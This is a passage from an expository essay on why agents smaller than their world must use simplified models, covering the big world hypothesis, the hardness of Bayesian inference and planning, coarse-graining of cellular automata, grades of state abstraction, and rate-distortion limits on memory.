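John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, is a good test case. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These two rules are the complete laws of this world, but they only determine how one state leads to the next. Somebody who knows only the rules can't say whether a particular cell is alive. Specifying which cells of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid are alive now takes a million bits, one for each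 cell.

Agents in our world face the same problem on a much larger scale. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording only whether each molecule is in the left or right half of the container would fill about three billion one-terabyte drives.

Data compression helps if the state has a pattern, but most states don't. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit states can be shortened by more than ten bits. An agent that has to be ready for any state gains almost nothing from compression. Compression may help much more in a world where some states are more likely than others, such as one full of walls, roads and repeated shapes, but k bits of memory still can't distinguish more than 2ᵏ cases.

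The objection does succeed if a short description determines the whole state of the world. In the Game of Life, one pattern of five live cells on an otherwise empty grid grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules, the five cells and the number of steps determine the whole grid at any moment. If our universe is deterministic and began in a simple state, a short description could determine its present state too. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent would have a short, complete model, but to find out what was around the next corner it would have to calculate forward from the beginning of the universe. If the laws involve chance, the short description isn't enough even in principle, because it leaves out the results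 of the chance events.

### The big world hypothesis

The counting argument shows that an agent's model of the whole world must leave something out, but the omission need not make the agent worse at its task. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly with a model that covers only the game.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), proposed the *big world hypothesis* that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), such an agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. The hypothesis could be true of driving and false of noughts and crosses, so it needs evidence from the tasks people care about.

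Javed and Sutton also expect it to stay true as computers improve. One of their reasons, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that greater computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which is harder to simulate. This is a good reason to expect that no agent will be able to predict everything its sensors pick up, but a weaker reason to expect that agents will always be too small for their tasks. A sharper camera at the drawbridge produces much more data, but the driver still needs to know only whether the bridge is up.

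Researchers studying agents in a big world usually have to make the agent small by hand, for example by limiting its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, instead place the agent inside its environment. The environment must be able to carry out any computation, and each small region of it must change according to the same local rule. The Game of Life meets both conditions, since one can build a general-purpose computer out of its cells and every cell follows the same rule. An agent is a pattern in a finite group of cells, some of which are its inputs, some its outputs, and the rest its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life only to show that such environments exist, not to suggest programming agents this way.

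The local rule shows why prediction takes so much information. A cell's next state depends on a 3-by-3 block of cells, its state two steps ahead on a 5-by-5 block, and its state 100 steps ahead on a 201-by-201 block, or 40,401 cells. As the agent predicts further ahead, an agent of fixed size soon has too few cells to store the states it would need.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so it can't produce some behaviours. An agent with 3 bits of internal state has only eight states. If its inputs don't change, it must start repeating itself within eight steps, so it can't follow a nine-step routine.

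They then define a goal for which extra capacity is always useful. An agent's *interactivity* is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past ones. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero, because its behaviour is easy to describe either way. One that acts at random also scores about zero, because its past is no help. If it repeats a random sequence of 1,000 bits from its past, it scores about 1,000. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest achievable score rises roughly in proportion to capacity. They also argue that an agent that stops learning scores less than it could, so the goal meets the two conditions for a simulated big world in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024):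 extra capacity never stops paying off, and the best limited agent never stops learning.

The proof that capacity limits the score assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour. This seems doubtful when the inputs come from outside, because an agent with hardly any memory could score highly by copying a long, complicated signal that repeats. The result about learning also depends heavily on the choice of goal. For learning agents, Lewandowski and colleagues use a version of the score that measures how much better a predictor does if it keeps learning than if it stops, so a predictor that has stopped learning scores zero by definition. This doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, must always keep learning.

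Lewandowski and colleagues used an agent that observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chose each action from the previous one, and another part of the agent, the predictor, learned to predict the actions. The network's objective was to produce actions that the predictor could predict if it kept learning but not if it stopped. The experiment compared ordinary deep networks, which set negative values to zero between layers, with deep linear networks, which omit that step. A deep linear network can represent no more than a single linear layer can, but it learns differently.

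The ordinary networks soon failed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. The linear networks kept going, with actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. Making them wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot.

This doesn't show that ordinary networks can't keep adapting. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have suited the linear networks better. The networks had at most four layers, but the training method looked ten steps ahead, which made them behave during training as if they had up to 40. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the difference.

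## Why exact reasoning under uncertainty is too costly

Even an agent with enough memory for a good model may not have time to work out what the model implies. Probability theory gives rules for combining everything the agent knows, for example to find how likely a drawbridge is to be open given the weather, the hour and the queue ahead. In the worst cases, applying these rules exactly would take longer than any realistic computer could run.

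### Thirty yes-or-no variables

Suppose a driver's morning depends on 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is raining, whether the schools are open and whether the bridge is up. The most direct way to describe how they go together is a table that gives the probability of every combination. There are 2³⁰ combinations, and the last probability follows from the others because they all add up to 1, so the table needs

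2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823

numbers. A laptop could store them, but the driver could never learn them from experience. Even if no two mornings were alike, she would need 2.9 million years to see every combination once.

A *Bayesian network* (also called a belief network) needs far fewer numbers. It puts the variables in order and lists, for each one, the earlier variables it directly depends on. Whether the bridge is up might depend on the tide, the hour and whether it is a holiday. Those three have 2³ = 8 combinations, so eight numbers give the chance that the bridge is up in each case. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, the whole network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

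The network needs so few numbers only because it assumes independence. If each variable depended on all the earlier ones, it would need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ numbers, which is 2³⁰ − 1 again. The network loses no accuracy if the assumption is true, but if it is only roughly true, the network is already a simplification. Suppose the bridge and the tunnel are each blocked on 10% of mornings. A network that treats them as independent predicts that both will be blocked on 1% of mornings. If large concerts tend to block both, the real figure might be 5%, and a driver who relies on the tunnel when the bridge is blocked will be stranded five times as often as she expects.

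### Drawing conclusions from a network

A network of only 240 numbers can still be slow to compute with. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable in general. His proof uses the fact that a small network can encode a very difficult puzzle.

For example, take a puzzle with 100 switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". A solution is a setting of the switches that meets every condition. To turn this into a network, let a fair coin decide each switch. Add a variable for each condition that records whether its three switches meet it, and then a chain of variables that checks off the conditions one at a time. No variable depends on more than three others. The last variable in the chain is "yes" only if all the conditions hold, so its probability is

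(number of solutions) / 2¹⁰⁰.

A fast way to calculate this probability would also be a fast way to tell whether the puzzle has a solution, even though there are about 10³⁰ settings to try. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Exact inference is NP-hard. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, the time it takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network, though nobody has proved that NP-hard problems must take this long. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

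Even rough estimates can be hard to compute. Suppose someone knows that all the conditions hold and wants the probability that switch 1 is on. If she always answers 50%, she is never off by more than 50 percentage points. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller error is also NP-hard, because someone with such estimates could solve the puzzle. An estimate of 50% or more would mean that the true probability is above zero, so some solution has switch 1 on. An estimate below 50% would mean that some solution has it off. She could set switch 1 to match, ask about switch 2 with switch 1 fixed, and continue until she had set all 100.

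Some estimates are easy, though. Before the driver has observed anything, she can estimate the probability that any variable has a given value by simulating 10,000 mornings and counting those on which it does. The typical error is at most half a percentage point, however complicated the network is. Explaining an unusual observation is harder, because she can count only the simulated mornings on which the same thing happened. If it happens on one morning in a million, 10,000 simulations will almost certainly include no such morning.

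Instead of probabilities, the driver might want the single most likely account of what is going on, with a yes or no for every variable she can't see. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (Shimony, 1994) showed that finding this account is NP-hard even when the size of the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij) summarizes later work, which found that finding an account nearly as likely as the best one is just as hard.

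### Planning with hidden states

Planning adds choices to these calculations. If an agent can always see which state the world is in, it can plan backwards. It finds the best action in each state on the last step, uses the results to find the best actions on the step before, and continues back to the first step. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, this takes about 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, describe such problems as solvable in time polynomial in the number of states. However, just 30 yes-or-no variables produce about a billion states. They also show that dividing the work among many processors most likely can't speed it up greatly, unless the result of every action is certain.

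If part of the state is hidden, the agent has to base its actions on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and about 10³⁰ after 100. The main obstacle is time, because a planner could reuse the same memory for each history but couldn't get through them all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this kind of planning is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. A fast method is even less likely to exist for these problems than for the switch puzzle.

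When an agent has no deadline for acting, even unlimited computing time may not be enough to determine whether a good enough plan exists. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, considered agents that know the state only as a set of probabilities and may act forever. They proved that no program can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some plan achieves a given standard. Such problems are called *undecidable*.

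An agent can sometimes avoid undecidability by accepting a small error. Suppose that each day's reward counts 10% less than the previous day's. Everything after the first 100 days then carries 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the total weight, or less than 0.003%. An agent that ignores those later rewards only has to plan for 100 days, which is hard but decidable. Madani and colleagues found that this doesn't work if the distant future counts as much as the present, because even approximating the answer is then undecidable.

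### What the hardness results prove

*Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, from the French national research organization CNRS, lists many such results and concludes that "the only way out is to simplify the problem". But the ways out it then describes include general approximation methods such as sampling, which can leave the model unchanged. When the driver simulates 10,000 mornings, she uses all 30 variables and all 240 numbers. She simplifies her reasoning but keeps her model, which was the second of Simon's two options. The hardness of inference therefore doesn't show that an agent must drop anything from its model.

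It doesn't even show that the agent must give up exact answers, because the results concern the worst cases. An NP-hard problem has no known method that is fast on every case, but the cases an agent actually meets may be easy. Suppose the variables are traffic jams at 30 junctions in a row, and each junction depends only on the one before. If one junction is jammed, the next is jammed 80% of the time, and if it is clear, the next is jammed 10% of the time. When the chance of a jam at one junction is p, the chance at the next is

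0.8p + 0.1(1 − p).

If the first junction is jammed, the chances of a jam at the following ones are 80%, 66%, 56% and so on. Calculating the exact chance for the last junction takes 29 such steps.

Inference is harder in a city grid, even if each junction depends only on its neighbours to the north and west. One can still work across the grid a column at a time, but one must track every combination of jams in the column, because the same jam further west may have affected several of its junctions. A column of 10 junctions has 1,024 combinations, and a column of 40 has over a trillion. The *treewidth* of a network measures, roughly, how many variables one must consider together in this way. It is 1 for the row of junctions and about 40 for the larger grid. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, exact inference remains feasible as the network grows.

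Kwisthout and colleagues accept all this, and argue that approximation is generally intractable too. Their argument challenges the many psychologists who explain perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and who answer the charge of intractability by saying that the brain only approximates this inference. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge that approximate algorithms often run fast and give good results, but say this happens only in a restricted set of cases, where the problem is tractable anyway. They therefore want psychologists to state which restrictions make a task feasible, such as low treewidth, and to check that the problems people actually face satisfy them.

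Their argument is strongest for finding the most likely explanation. Kwisthout (2015) still considered it unclear whether approximating such explanations is ever feasible when computing them exactly is not. The argument is weaker for plain prediction, where the driver's simulated mornings give good estimates in any network, even when exact inference is infeasible. But an error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to the probability being estimated. A bridge collapse with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not occur in any of 10,000 simulations, so the driver would estimate its chance as zero, and the difference may matter a great deal to them.

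Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt, no agent can solve every problem of inference and planning exactly in a reasonable time. An agent with limited time will therefore make some errors unless the problems it faces have structure that makes them easier. Using a coarser model is often a good way to save time at the risk of errors, but the agent could instead use sampling, ignore the distant future or apply rules of thumb to a detailed model.

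### Systems with no known shortcut

Prediction can be slow even without uncertainty. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if no method finds its state after a million steps much faster than working through every step. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists find complex systems hard to understand.

His standard examples are the elementary cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the new colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules have obvious shortcuts. Under rule 240, each cell copies its left neighbour, so a cell's colour after a million steps is the starting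 colour of the cell a million places to its left. Rule 110, however, can carry out any computation that any computer can, and some questions about its future are undecidable.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether complex physical systems become predictable if one gives up some of the detail. They grouped the cells of a cellular automaton into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a coarse rule that makes no mistakes, so that for every starting pattern, running the original rule for N steps and then grouping the cells gives the same result as grouping them first and running the coarse rule for one step.

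Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into pairs and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-state rule correctly tracks empty stretches, moving traffic and jams without recording each car's exact position.

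Rule 146 is a more surprising case, since its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into threes and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The resulting coarse rule is rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid stretch of L black coarse cells therefore shrinks to L − 2t after t coarse steps, so one can tell immediately when it will disappear. Changing a single cell at the start can alter the detailed pattern of rule 146 over an ever wider area without necessarily changing the coarse forecast.

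However, the forecast leaves out nearly everything. If the starting colours are random, a block is black after two coarse steps only if 15 particular cells all started black, which has a 1 in 32,768 chance. After six steps of the original rule, the coarse picture is almost entirely white, while the original pattern is as busy as it was at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, but they counted a rule as a success even if they could merge only a few states. For example, they reduced the 64 possible six-cell blocks of rule 110 to 63. They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. The coarse cell was black only for the block white-black-white-black-white, which rule 110 never produces, so the coarse version predicts only that this pattern will not appear after the start. They acknowledged that this was trivial. They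 later found a better example in another automaton that can carry out any computation, though they had to fill in some unspecified parts of its rule. Its coarse version correctly predicts that three kinds of structure will stay where they are and ignores everything else.

The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain were 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. The first three produce random-looking patterns, but rule 154 behaves quite regularly, so a rule's appearance is an imperfect guide to whether it has a coarse version. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. The table of possible changes for a larger block is enormous, but the same short rule generates all of it, so it is highly structured. At a block size of two, about a third of the elementary rules could be reduced to two colours, compared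 with about one in 16 million randomly chosen automata with the same number of states. From this evidence they conjectured, but didn't prove, that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

Finding the coarse version can itself take a great deal of computation. There are 2^N possible blocks of N cells, and each can become either black or white, so there are 2^(2^N) ways to group them. For blocks of seven cells, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a thousandth of a second each would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all of them on a laptop by abandoning a partial grouping as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 stubborn rules. Nobody knows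 how to prove that a rule has no coarse version at any scale. Similarly, Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, reports that agents with limited memory have a unique smallest description that merges all the histories they can't tell apart, but the proof doesn't give a fast way to find it.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. This is a good reason not to give up on a system just because its details are unpredictable. But the gas law describes the air as a whole and can't be used to predict where a particular molecule will be. Likewise, knowing that one pattern of five cells never reappears under rule 110 isn't enough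 to work out what a computation running on it will produce. A driver can use the coarse version of the traffic rule to predict where the jams will be, but not whether her own car will get across the drawbridge before it goes up.

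## What a model can leave out, and what the omission costs

A traffic forecast leaves out individual cars, and whether that matters depends on what the agent has to do. For planning problems, computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which details an agent can drop without doing worse, and how much worse it can do if it drops others.

### A door and some wallpaper

A *state abstraction* is a function φ that maps each detailed state s to a merged state φ(s). The agent sees only φ(s), so it has to treat s₁ and s₂ alike if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂).

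Suppose a robot is in a building of ten squares, arranged in two columns of five. A wall runs between the columns, with a door at the bottom and a permanent gap at the top. The robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. Each move takes one minute, even if the robot hits a wall or the closed door and stays where it is, except that going through the open door takes two. The trip therefore takes 2 minutes if the door is open. If it's closed, the robot has to go up four squares, across one and down four, which takes 9 minutes. The door stays open or closed for the whole trip. The building also has one of ten wallpapers, so ten robot positions, two door positions and ten wallpapers give 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 detailed states.

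Merging the wallpapers leaves 20 states and doesn't lengthen any trip, because the wallpaper has no effect on any move. Merging the open and closed doors does lengthen trips. If the door is open on half of all trips, a robot that can see it takes 5.5 minutes on average. A robot that can't see it, and has one fixed move for each square, must either push at the door every time, and never arrive when it is closed, or always go the long way round, which takes 9 minutes. The merger therefore adds an average of 3.5 minutes per trip. If the door is open on a fraction p of trips, the merger adds an average of 7p minutes. For a door that is open on one trip in a hundred, that is about four seconds, so the robot can reasonably ignore the door.

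The damage can be worse if the robot plans with the merged states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual way to build a model from them, which is to average the results of each action over the detailed states inside each merged one. The averaged model predicts that pushing at the door works half the time, regardless of how earlier pushes turned out, so the expected time by way of the door is only 3 minutes. A robot that relied on this model would keep pushing at a closed door forever.

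A robot that remembers one failed push can try the door and go the long way round if the door doesn't open, which takes 6 minutes on average. This one bit of memory removes all but half a minute of the loss.

### Five grades of abstraction

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize five grades of abstraction that they had defined in 2006. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem like the robot's, in which the agent always sees the full state.) The grades differ in what two states must have in common before the agent may merge them. From strictest to loosest, they allow the following reductions of the building's 200 states:

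| What merged states must share | Fewest merged states |
|---|---|
| How long each move takes and which merged states it leads to | 19 |
| The total time after each move, whatever rule the robot follows from then on | 19 |
| The total time after each move, if the robot does its best from then on | 14 |
| The best move and the total time it leads to | 12 |
| The best move | 3 |

At the strictest grade, the robot can ignore the wallpaper, but it has to track the door everywhere except at the destination, because the trip is over there. At the third grade, it can ignore the door throughout the right-hand column, because the best route never goes back. It can also merge the fourth square up on the right with the second square up on the left when the door is open. Both are three minutes from the destination, and the other moves from each are equally bad, so the robot doesn't need to know which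 side of the wall it is on.

The fourth grade also merges the two states of the door in the top left corner. Going right from there takes 5 minutes in total whether the door is open or closed. Going down takes 6 with the door open and 7 with it closed, but a robot that never goes down from there doesn't need to know the difference. At the last grade, only "go up", "go down" and "go right" remain.

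An abstraction that meets one grade also meets all the looser ones. Some game-playing programs use models that predict only values and good moves, and these models are closer to the looser grades than to the strictest.

Walsh and his co-authors report that planning with merged states gives the best behaviour at the first four grades but can fail at the fifth. An abstraction at that grade can be detailed enough to store a solution but too coarse to find it. Suppose a driver reaches a fork between two motorways, one to her office and one to another city. The best action on both motorways is to keep driving, so the fifth grade allows her to merge them. She can still reach her office by following a rule that lists the correct turn at the fork and "keep driving" afterwards. But if she has to plan the trip with the merged map, both turns lead to the same place, so she has no reason to prefer the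 correct one.

Learning by trial and error is slightly more demanding than planning. In Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, the agent keeps updating its estimates of how good each action is in each state. Walsh and colleagues report that at the fourth grade these estimates may never settle if the agent keeps changing its behaviour, although the action with the highest estimate is still the best.

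The ordering of the first two grades has an exception. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) points out that the strictest grade does not guarantee equal results under every rule of behaviour, because a rule may react to irrelevant details. If a robot pushes at the door when the wallpaper has stripes and goes round when it has flowers, its travel time depends on the wallpaper. The classic result holds for rules that ignore such details. The best rule can always ignore them, but a half-trained agent may not.

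### When states are only nearly alike

Outside such toy buildings, few situations are exactly alike, so an agent that merges only identical ones will merge almost nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) calculated how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only similar, in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. In their set-up, each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the previous step's. The agent may merge two states if the value of every action, assuming the best behaviour afterwards, differs between them by at most ε.

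They first show that the action values in the merged model are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). When the agent picks the action that looks best, it may be overrating that action and underrating a better one, so a single choice costs it at most twice that amount. It can make such a mistake at every step, and the total loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

If γ is 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10 and the bound is 200ε. With an ε of 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of the possible 10. With an ε of 0.05, the bound is uninformative because it equals the largest possible total. The states must match much more closely for an agent that gives more weight to future rewards. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, and the bound reaches it when ε is only 0.005.

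The guarantee is far weaker if the agent judges similarity by the model itself, that is, by whether each action has nearly the same reward and nearly the same chance of leading to each state. Small differences in these chances can add up over all the states an action might lead to. The bound becomes

2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where N is the number of detailed states. With 200 states and γ = 0.9, this is about 360,000ε, so it guarantees something only if ε is below about 0.00003. These are worst cases, and Abel and colleagues found in simulations that agents could merge states while losing little. But the formulas do suggest that a slightly wrong model is more dangerous than slightly wrong values.

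Grouping by similarity, unlike grouping by equality, can also leave no single natural way to draw the groups. If a driver merges routes whose times differ by at most a minute, she can merge a 10-minute route with an 11-minute one, or the 11-minute one with a 12-minute one, but not all three. One remedy in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* is to round the values up to the next multiple of some fixed amount and merge states whose rounded values agree. Rounding always produces unambiguous groups, but it sometimes separates two states that are almost identical.

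### Merging histories instead of states

All this assumes that the agent sees the full state before φ discards part of it. Nixon asks which histories of observations an agent can merge when part of the state is hidden. He considers agents with a fixed number of internal memory states that act for T steps. Two histories are equivalent if, for every such agent, each later sequence of observations has the same probability after both. Nixon's unique smallest description merges all equivalent histories and preserves these forecasts exactly.

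The loss is zero for any goal that depends only on what the agent observes and does. Nixon also allows approximate merging, in which the forecasts after two merged histories may differ by up to e. His measure of the difference is the smallest average change that would turn one set of future observations into the other. The agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best achievable result, is then at most

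2LTe,

where L is the largest difference in reward that can go with one unit of difference in the forecasts. If L = 1, T = 10 and e = 0.05, the regret is at most 2 × 1 × 10 × 0.05 = 1.0. If each step can earn at most 1, that is a tenth of the largest possible total.

The bound is no help in the Tiger problem, a standard test case in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen for an unreliable hint. The reward is -1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door, and -100 for opening the other. Nixon sets L at 110, the gap between the best reward and the worst. With the same T and e, the bound is also 110, as large as the difference between opening the right door and opening the wrong one.

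Merging histories that lead to the same future observations can fail when the reward depends on something the agent can't observe. The clearest case is an agent with one action left and no observations to come. Since no history leads to any further observations, the rule allows the agent to merge "it growled on the left" with "it growled on the right". An agent can therefore exactly forecast everything it will see and still choose badly if the outcome depends on a hidden detail.

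### The price of limited memory

The grades show which distinctions an agent can drop without doing worse. An agent with too little memory may also have to drop some that matter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the best such an agent can do in what is now called *rate–distortion theory*.

Suppose a caretaker robot has 500 bits of memory and has to remember which of 1,000 doors are open. Each door is equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the others. If the robot records 500 doors exactly and guesses the rest, it gets about 25% of all the doors wrong. It can do better by recording facts about several doors at once. If it groups the doors in threes and uses one bit per group to record whether most are open, it also gets 25% wrong, but uses only a third of a bit per door rather than half a bit. Recording one door in each group and guessing the other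 two uses the same memory as this and gets 33% wrong.

Shannon's theory gives the limit for all such schemes. To keep the share of errors down to D, the robot needs at least

1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

bits per door. This equals half a bit when D is about 0.11, so with 500 bits the robot will get about 110 doors wrong on average, however cleverly it encodes them. Getting close to the limit requires encoding many doors together, which takes more computation, so the robot would be saving memory at the expense of time.

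The formula counts every error equally, and a different measure of error changes the best use of the same memory. In the small building, recording the wallpaper takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and recording the door takes one. If only errors about the door count, a robot with one spare bit should use it to record the door, and it loses nothing by leaving out the wallpaper.

The economist Christopher Sims applied this mathematics to people in his theory of *rational inattention*. In his account, people have far more information available than they can take in, so they budget their attention as they would budget their money. A shopper who doesn't notice a small price change may be behaving sensibly, because her attention is more useful elsewhere.

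Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a price on changing one's behaviour. An agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x) of taking each action x, and thinking changes them to p(x). The agent chooses p to maximize

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

where U(x) is the benefit of action x and β is larger the cheaper thinking is. The best probabilities are proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). If β is zero, the agent sticks to its default, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action.

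Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Each morning one of them is quicker, each is equally likely to be, and taking the quicker one is worth 1 to her. If β = 2, she should aim to be right 88% of the time. Her net benefit is then 0.72, compared with 0.65 if she thinks hard enough to be right every time and 0.5 if she doesn't think at all. Her choices use about 0.47 bits of information each and are wrong 12% of the time, which fits Shannon's formula exactly.

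Ortega and Braun derived the logarithm from three assumptions: the cost of a change depends only on its probability, the costs of successive changes add up, and less probable changes cost more. But this cost is a poor measure of computation. Suppose someone thinks the puzzle with 100 switches is equally likely to have a solution or not. Learning which is true settles one yes-or-no question, so its cost in the theory is one bit, but working out the answer might take longer than the age of the universe.

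### Do different agents make the same omissions?

Nixon's theorem implies that two agents merge the same histories if they have the same sensors, memory limit and number of steps, and each keeps the smallest description that preserves its forecasts. Nayebi reports a similar result for agents that face the same tasks. If both perform almost as well as possible and neither keeps more distinctions than it needs, they group situations in the same way, although they may label the groups differently.

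Both results assume that the agents are minimal, but real agents may keep distinctions they don't need. The agents must also have something in common to begin with. A robot that hangs wallpaper has to remember the wallpaper but may be able to forget the door. Nixon also shows that a smaller set of possible agents can only lead to a coarser description, so a simpler agent might merge histories that a more capable one has to keep apart.

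John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that agents with different goals will often arrive at the same abstractions. He argues that this happens because only a small amount of information about any part of the world affects things far away from it. A driver five miles from an accident is affected by how many lanes are closed and for how long, but not by the make of the cars or the pattern of the broken glass. The same is true of a bus company or somebody waiting for a parcel, so all three have reason to keep the same summary even though they want different things. The argument works best for distant effects, since a police officer at the scene might need to know the pattern of the broken glass.

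In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that as neural networks improve, they represent the world in more similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. One of their tests compared which items each of two networks represented as most alike. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap remained low in absolute terms, and the researchers left open how to interpret this.

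Later results are mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the internal codes of different text models without any examples of the same text in both codes. This would be very hard if the codes did not share some structure. However, the models had all learned from human writing, so they had much the same world to summarize. In the same year Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that produce practically the same image. Some came from an evolutionary process in which people picked the pictures they liked, and others from ordinary training. The evolved networks tended to have separate parts for meaningful features of the image, while the trained ones lacked this neat organization. Two systems can therefore behave alike on a task but be organized differently inside.

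Convergence is most plausible for agents that share much of their data and many of their tasks. There is much less evidence that an agent with unfamiliar senses or aims would leave out the same things as a person.

### Finding out what is irrelevant

The robot's designer could merge the wallpapers because she already knew how the building worked. Without such knowledge, an agent has to discover what it can ignore. To apply the third grade exactly, it must know the best total time after every move from every square, which means it has already solved the problem the abstraction was supposed to make easier. Abel and colleagues raise this objection to exact abstractions and offer approximate ones partly for this reason, because an agent might estimate that two states are similar without solving the whole problem. An agent can apply the strictest grade without a solution if it has a full model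 of the building. Even then, finding the abstraction that leaves the fewest states is NP-hard in general, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*.

An agent can reduce the work of finding which variables to ignore by doing it on small problems and reusing the result on large ones. Walsh and colleagues have an agent solve several practice tasks, work out which variables mattered, and ignore the others in later tasks. In their example, an agent on a grid also has a colour and a counter, and can change either for a penalty. The penalty for changing colour is larger for some colours than for others, but the change never helps the agent reach its goal. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action therefore has to keep the colour and can drop only the counter, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. If the colour and counter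 each have 100 possible values, the first abstraction reduces the number of versions of every square from 10,000 to 100, and the second reduces it to one.

To be safe, their method keeps any variable that mattered in at least one practice task. They admit that this may not be enough if the practice tasks are few or the new task is unusual. For example, a robot that had practised only in buildings with open doors would leave doors out of its model.

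Deciding what to leave out takes work, and often someone other than the agent does it. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* observes that a human usually has to supply the abstraction, and proposes statistical tests to find irrelevant variables in tasks the agent has already learned. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based RL* (2015), the agent receives candidate abstractions and has to estimate from data how good they are. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats choosing yes-or-no concepts for an agent as a choice of abstraction too. It counts a set of concepts as good if situations with the same description have nearly the same action values, so somebody has to know or estimate those values first.

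An agent that acts on a coarse model therefore doesn't need to hold the richer one itself. A driver's map can leave out nearly everything because surveyors once looked at much more. But if the world changes, the driver may need the discarded details to find out that they now matter. Suppose the building's managers start putting up red wallpaper wherever a door is closed. A robot that still records the wallpaper could learn the connection after a few trips, but one that treats all wallpaper as the same couldn't notice it even after a thousand.

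## When a simpler model predicts better than a complex one

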